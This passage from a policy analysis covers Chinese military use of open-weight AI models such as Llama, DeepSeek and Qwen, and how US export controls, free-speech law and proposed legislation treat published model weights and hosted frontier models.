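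Others did build on the weights. Renmin University of China's *YuLan LLaMA 2 13b* describes a chatbot that staff and students made by adding Chinese words to Llama 2's vocabulary and training the model further on Chinese and English text. Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca-2's *Chinese-LLaMA-2-1.3B* comes from a similar project. These developers saved the cost of the original training. Meta's licence evidently had some influence on Renmin, which wanted to publish openly, though none on the ChatBIT team. For its LLaMA-based models, Renmin published only the differences from Meta's weights, so that users had to obtain the originals themselves.

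DeepSeek also used Llama's weights, in January 2025, but it did so to put some of the reasoning skill of its own model, R1, into the American model. Alongside R1, it released six smaller models, two based on Llama and four on Qwen, which it had made by fine-tuning existing models on about 800,000 samples, mostly R1's worked answers. In DeepSeek's tests, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter Llama version, so DeepSeek could have managed without Llama.

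### What the PLA could have used in 2024

Chinese alternatives to the small Llama models were already available in 2023, and they were much better in Chinese. The table gives results that Baichuan, a Chinese developer, published for models of similar size. C-Eval, a Chinese-language counterpart of MMLU, has four possible answers per question, so guessing scores about 25.

| Model | Country | C-Eval | MMLU |
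|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | United States | 27.1 | 35.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | United States | 28.9 | 45.7 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | China | 50.2 | 45.9 |
| Baichuan2-7B | China | 54.0 | 54.2 |

Baichuan had an incentive to make the last row look good, but ChatGLM2, a competitor's model, also scored far above both Llamas in Chinese. The ChatBIT team probably chose LLaMA for convenience, since Vicuna's developers had published their code and shown that the method worked.

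Military researchers also knew about Chinese alternatives to Llama. Haver found a December 2024 patent application by Geng Guotong, one of the two Academy of Military Sciences researchers who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, for a system that writes Chinese news briefs from English websites. The application lists Llama alongside ChatGLM, Qwen and a Baichuan model. Another NORINCO institute based its design for a military intelligence model on ChatGLM. DataExa, a defence contractor, had Llama on its development platform in 2023 but used ChatGLM for its intelligence chatbot.

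Cheung told Reuters that the ChatBIT paper was the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically trying to use open models for military purposes. The papers establish that and show that a licence cannot stop a foreign military from using a model, but they do not show a military gain that depended on Llama. Secret programmes don't publish papers, so a more important use could have gone unseen. The argument would be stronger if researchers had used Llama 3.1 405B, which had no Chinese open equivalent for several months in 2024, but ChatBIT and the AVIC and NORINCO studies all used older, smaller models.

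### The move to DeepSeek and Qwen

The evidence from 2025 onwards is mostly about Chinese models. Haver counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defence-industry procurement records by late May 2025, though some documents were counted more than once. The first dated from February, within weeks of R1's release, and DeepSeek appeared far more often than Qwen or ChatGLM. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of separate documents over about six months of 2025. In February 2025, NORINCO, whose researchers had tried Llama 2 the year before, unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025).

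The requests are often for specific tasks. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe one from August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images, and another for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. By 2026 the choice of models had widened. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news report on the House committees' joint investigation, describes a project announced in May that required DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models, all Chinese, to run on a military network with no internet connection.

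A procurement notice shows what a military wants to buy, so it is better evidence of demand than an academic paper, but it doesn't prove use. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation reports that PLA researchers have complained about unstable tactical advice and tests too small to trust. Some of this literature is also technically unreliable. One complaint is that R1 is too large for small drones while the "more compact" V3 would fit, but the two models are the same size.

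Quality is not the only reason for the change. McFaul and Bresnick note that many of the procurement documents require domestic technology. If the PLA applies that requirement to models, it might choose a Chinese model even when an American one is better.

The preference for domestic models has at least one exception. The Independent reported that a PLA hospital had approved "R1-70B" to suggest treatment plans, and McFaul and Bresnick found a PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100 chips for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. The only 70-billion-parameter model DeepSeek had released was a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama, so both institutions almost certainly meant that model. This is probably better evidence than ChatBIT that Llama reached the PLA, though the laboratory's interest in Qwen again suggests that the PLA had a substitute.

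Military researchers have also used closed-weight American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story, reports on a review of more than 80 papers and patents. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. That model could run entirely inside military networks, as the unit's classified work required. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a social media monitoring system, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

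## What export controls can do about published weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exports with both civilian and military uses. With few exceptions, the EAR don't apply to software or technology that is already public, so Meta did not need an export licence to publish Llama where Chinese military researchers could download it.

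### The exemption for published technology

The exemption for published material is in section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Unclassified software or technology counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists ways to publish, including through libraries, at open conferences and on public websites. The definition applies regardless of how powerful the item is or who downloads it.

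It is unclear whether the first LLaMA counts as published, because it reached the public through a leak and the text of the export rules doesn't address leaks. Later versions qualify much more clearly because almost anyone could download them, although Meta's licence restricted their use.

The exemption for published material in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already has two exceptions. Some encryption software stays under the EAR even after publication, and so do files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make a gun. The Commerce Department could presumably add model weights as a third. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the main US sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", a limit the EAR lack.

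### The free-speech objection

A third exception would face a challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get the government's permission before publishing. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Lawfare recounts that the State Department refused permission for both the source code and the paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

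*The Open Weight Paradox* overstates the strength of this precedent when it describes the courts as consistent. An appeals panel agreed with Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before any new ruling. In another case, a court in Washington let the State Department control the export of encryption code on a diskette, even though anyone could export the same code as a printed book.

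Weights are also further from ordinary speech than source code is, because programmers read each other's code to learn from it, while nobody reads the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model. The EAR already state that they control encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not its informational value, and the government could make the same argument more strongly about weights. But another Lawfare article warns that AI laws could fail against America's "stringent free speech protections" if lawmakers are careless about what they regulate.

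Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. A 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship provides a model. The court required a prompt decision and prompt review by a judge, and put the burden of proof on the censor. A licensing system for weights that followed those rules would be more likely to survive a court challenge.

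### The one general control on weights

The government has written one general export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, about 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

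Exporting such weights to any country would have required a licence. Companies based in the United States or 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany, could have received them under an exception if they met security conditions. The bureau would have presumed refusal for companies based elsewhere. It reasoned that one theft could permanently give a hostile group the model's full abilities, and that rivals without thousands of advanced chips could not train such models themselves.

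The bureau counted operations by the rule used earlier for Llama and included fine-tuning. It also tried to count distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data and, if the other model was closed, the operations spent training it. For example, a company might train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, using a fifth of them on answers from a closed model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The total would be at least 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the new model would need a licence.

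Entry 4E091 did not cover published weights. A note to the entry cites section 734.7 as the basis for this exclusion, but the bureau also defended it as a policy choice. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. Open weights also let small research groups study safety and small companies build products such as translation tools. The bureau concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks.

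The bureau drew on a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. The report, published on 30 July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1 405B was released, recommended monitoring open weights for risks instead of restricting them immediately. The bureau repeated the commitment to keep monitoring and to consider action if the risks grew.

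As a result, an American company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a powerful closed model to one bank in Brazil, and the bureau would probably have refused it. Yet the same company could have posted the weights for everyone, including the PLA, without a licence. This inconsistency was tolerable in January 2025 mainly because the companies with the strongest models did not want to publish them.

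### A threshold that rose with the best open model

The bureau also exempted closed models that were no better than what anyone could download. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when a stronger one was free. A closed model was exempt if training it took fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the most capable published model. "Match" meant equal performance on a combination of widely used benchmarks.

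Suppose the best open model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and no published method could match it with fewer. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would then be uncontrolled, even though that is twice the basic threshold. But if a published method could match the open model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, that number would become the threshold and the closed model would need a licence. Later improvements in methods would not lower the threshold.

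| Operations needed to match the best open model | Control starts at | Closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ | Further training allowed on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Controlled | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | 3.75 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | Uncontrolled | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |

The last column is for developers who train published weights further and keep the result closed. They could add up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the figure in the first column if that was higher. (The rule's introduction gives 2 × 10²⁵, but the legal text gives 2.5 × 10²⁵.) Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The job estimated earlier for a Chinese institute would take 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, about one hundred-thousandth of the lowest allowance.

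The rule's threshold depended on the best open model, whichever country it came from. If the rule were in force today, that model would probably be Kimi K3.1 Pro, and each stronger release from a Chinese company would exempt more American closed models from export controls. In effect, the bureau judged closed weights by how much they would add to what was already openly available, but it didn't apply that test to open weights, whose release could add far more to what China had.

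### The rule's fate

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes entry 4E091 as currently unenforced. The difference matters little to a company exporting weights unless a later administration wants to revive the entry.

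The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then supported open models, partly for their geopolitical value, and left the choice between open and closed release to developers. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models on 5 August. Commenting on the release, Kratsios recalled that Washington had been debating a ban a year earlier and said that America should "offer the best open models", according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official US Should Export Not Ban Open-Weight AI Models* (2025).

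### When answering a question became an export

On 12 June 2026, the same administration applied export controls to an AI model for the first time. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lawfare reports that the concern was a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks.

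Khawam explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality. According to CEPA, the department first loosened the block on Mythos and later lifted it for both models.

Both models were closed, so customers could access them only through Anthropic's servers. The Diffusion rule had put no new restrictions on this kind of access, which the bureau had described as a way to share the benefits of frontier models while keeping the weights secure. Seventeen months later, the department was treating this access as an export.

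Harvard Law Review doubts that the law allows this. The bureau had classed cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and had said that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could reply that customers can distil a model from its answers. But the EAR don't count giving a foreigner a program's object code (the form that a computer runs) inside the United States as an export, even though people can, with difficulty, work out the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive on similar grounds.

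Weights would be a much easier case for the government. Another Lawfare article calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. If answering a German customer's question is an export, sending that customer the weights surely is too. Yet section 734.7 exempts weights that a company has published. On a literal reading, Anthropic needed a licence to answer the question but could have published the model's weights without one.

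The government might not accept that reading if a company tried it with a frontier model. Until the upload, the weights are unpublished and therefore subject to the EAR. The letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" notice, which the bureau can use to tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence. The bureau could send another just before a release. No one has tested whether such a notice could forbid publication. The exemption lists posting on the internet as a form of publication, which favours the developer. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill might comply without challenging the notice. OpenAI limited the release of its most advanced model in 2026 after the White House raised concerns, according to CEPA.

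R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. That seems too strong for hosted models, since Anthropic had cut off users worldwide by midnight. But the paper is right about published weights. On 13 June, the day after the directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it.

### What Congress or the Commerce Department could do

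Current law sets no general limit on publishing weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would go further, proposing a safe harbour for American open weights that legally protects developers whose releases meet set conditions. The proposal makes sense when Chinese models lead among open ones, but it would be harder to defend if it also covered a model as strong as Fable 5.2.

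The government could also review models before release. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe two related proposals made in Congress in December 2026, neither of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

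Nobody can recall published weights, so the timing of a decision matters more than the power to make it. MONITOR's approval requirement would apply early enough if it covers open releases. The SAFE AI Act's power to block would help only if the regulator used it before publication. The draft would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause to third parties, and that burden would be heavier for a company that cannot monitor or update the copies in use.

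Both proposals concern whether a model is dangerous, not whether releasing it would help China. A regulator could find a model acceptably safe and approve its release even if China had nothing as good.

The government could address China's gain directly by delaying publication only for models stronger than the best one already available in China. The Diffusion rule's moving threshold could serve as a starting point. Under such a policy, Amazon could have published Ergo because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already out, but Anthropic would have to hold back the weights of Fable 5.2 for perhaps a few months.

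The difficulty is deciding when two models are equal. An American model can tie with a Chinese one on benchmarks overall and still be much better at cyberattacks, and officials cannot test unpublished Chinese models. Comparing training compute is a poor substitute for testing, since DeepSeek's V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 405B despite using far less.

Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, which would prohibit exports of AI technology to China, comes closest to a ban on open weights. A company that posts weights publicly can't reliably keep Chinese users from downloading them, so a court could well read the bill as forbidding open releases altogether. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights at all. An American ban could probably stop American companies, because they have addresses and assets within reach of US law, but Chinese models such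 as Kimi and Qwen would remain online.

Few in the industry want a ban on open-weight models. Google joined OpenAI in signing the July 2026 letter against restrictions a few days late. Anthropic never signed, but says it also opposes a ban, although Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks the company would ban everything that makes open models good.

US officials have threatened to put more Chinese developers on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports generally need a licence. This would not stop those developers from downloading American weights, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover published weights.

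### Scarce chips and free weights

Chip controls make free weights more valuable to China, because a lab with fewer chips needs longer to train its own model. By the earlier estimate, training Llama 3.1 405B took about 26 million chip-hours. The table shows how long that training would take on clusters of different sizes, and how fast each cluster could run the finished model at the same rate of calculation.

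| Chips like Meta's H100s | Days to train the model | Tokens per second when running it, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 110 | 5 million |
| 2,500 | 440 | 1.2 million |
| 500 | 2,200 | 250,000 |

A lab with a quarter of the chips saves four times as many days by downloading the model, but it can serve only a quarter as many users. Real output would be well below the figures in the last column, because chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Export controls therefore target memory too. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, and described it as critical both to training AI and to running it at scale.

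Chinese labs had been able to use American chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule affects running models as well as training them, though it has little effect on an assistant as small as ChatBIT.

If the new rule works, Chinese labs will take longer to train each new model. Amazon's Ergo offers them little today, but if Kimi's successors come more slowly and Amazon keeps improving Ergo, a later version could save them months of training that they would no longer have the chips to do.
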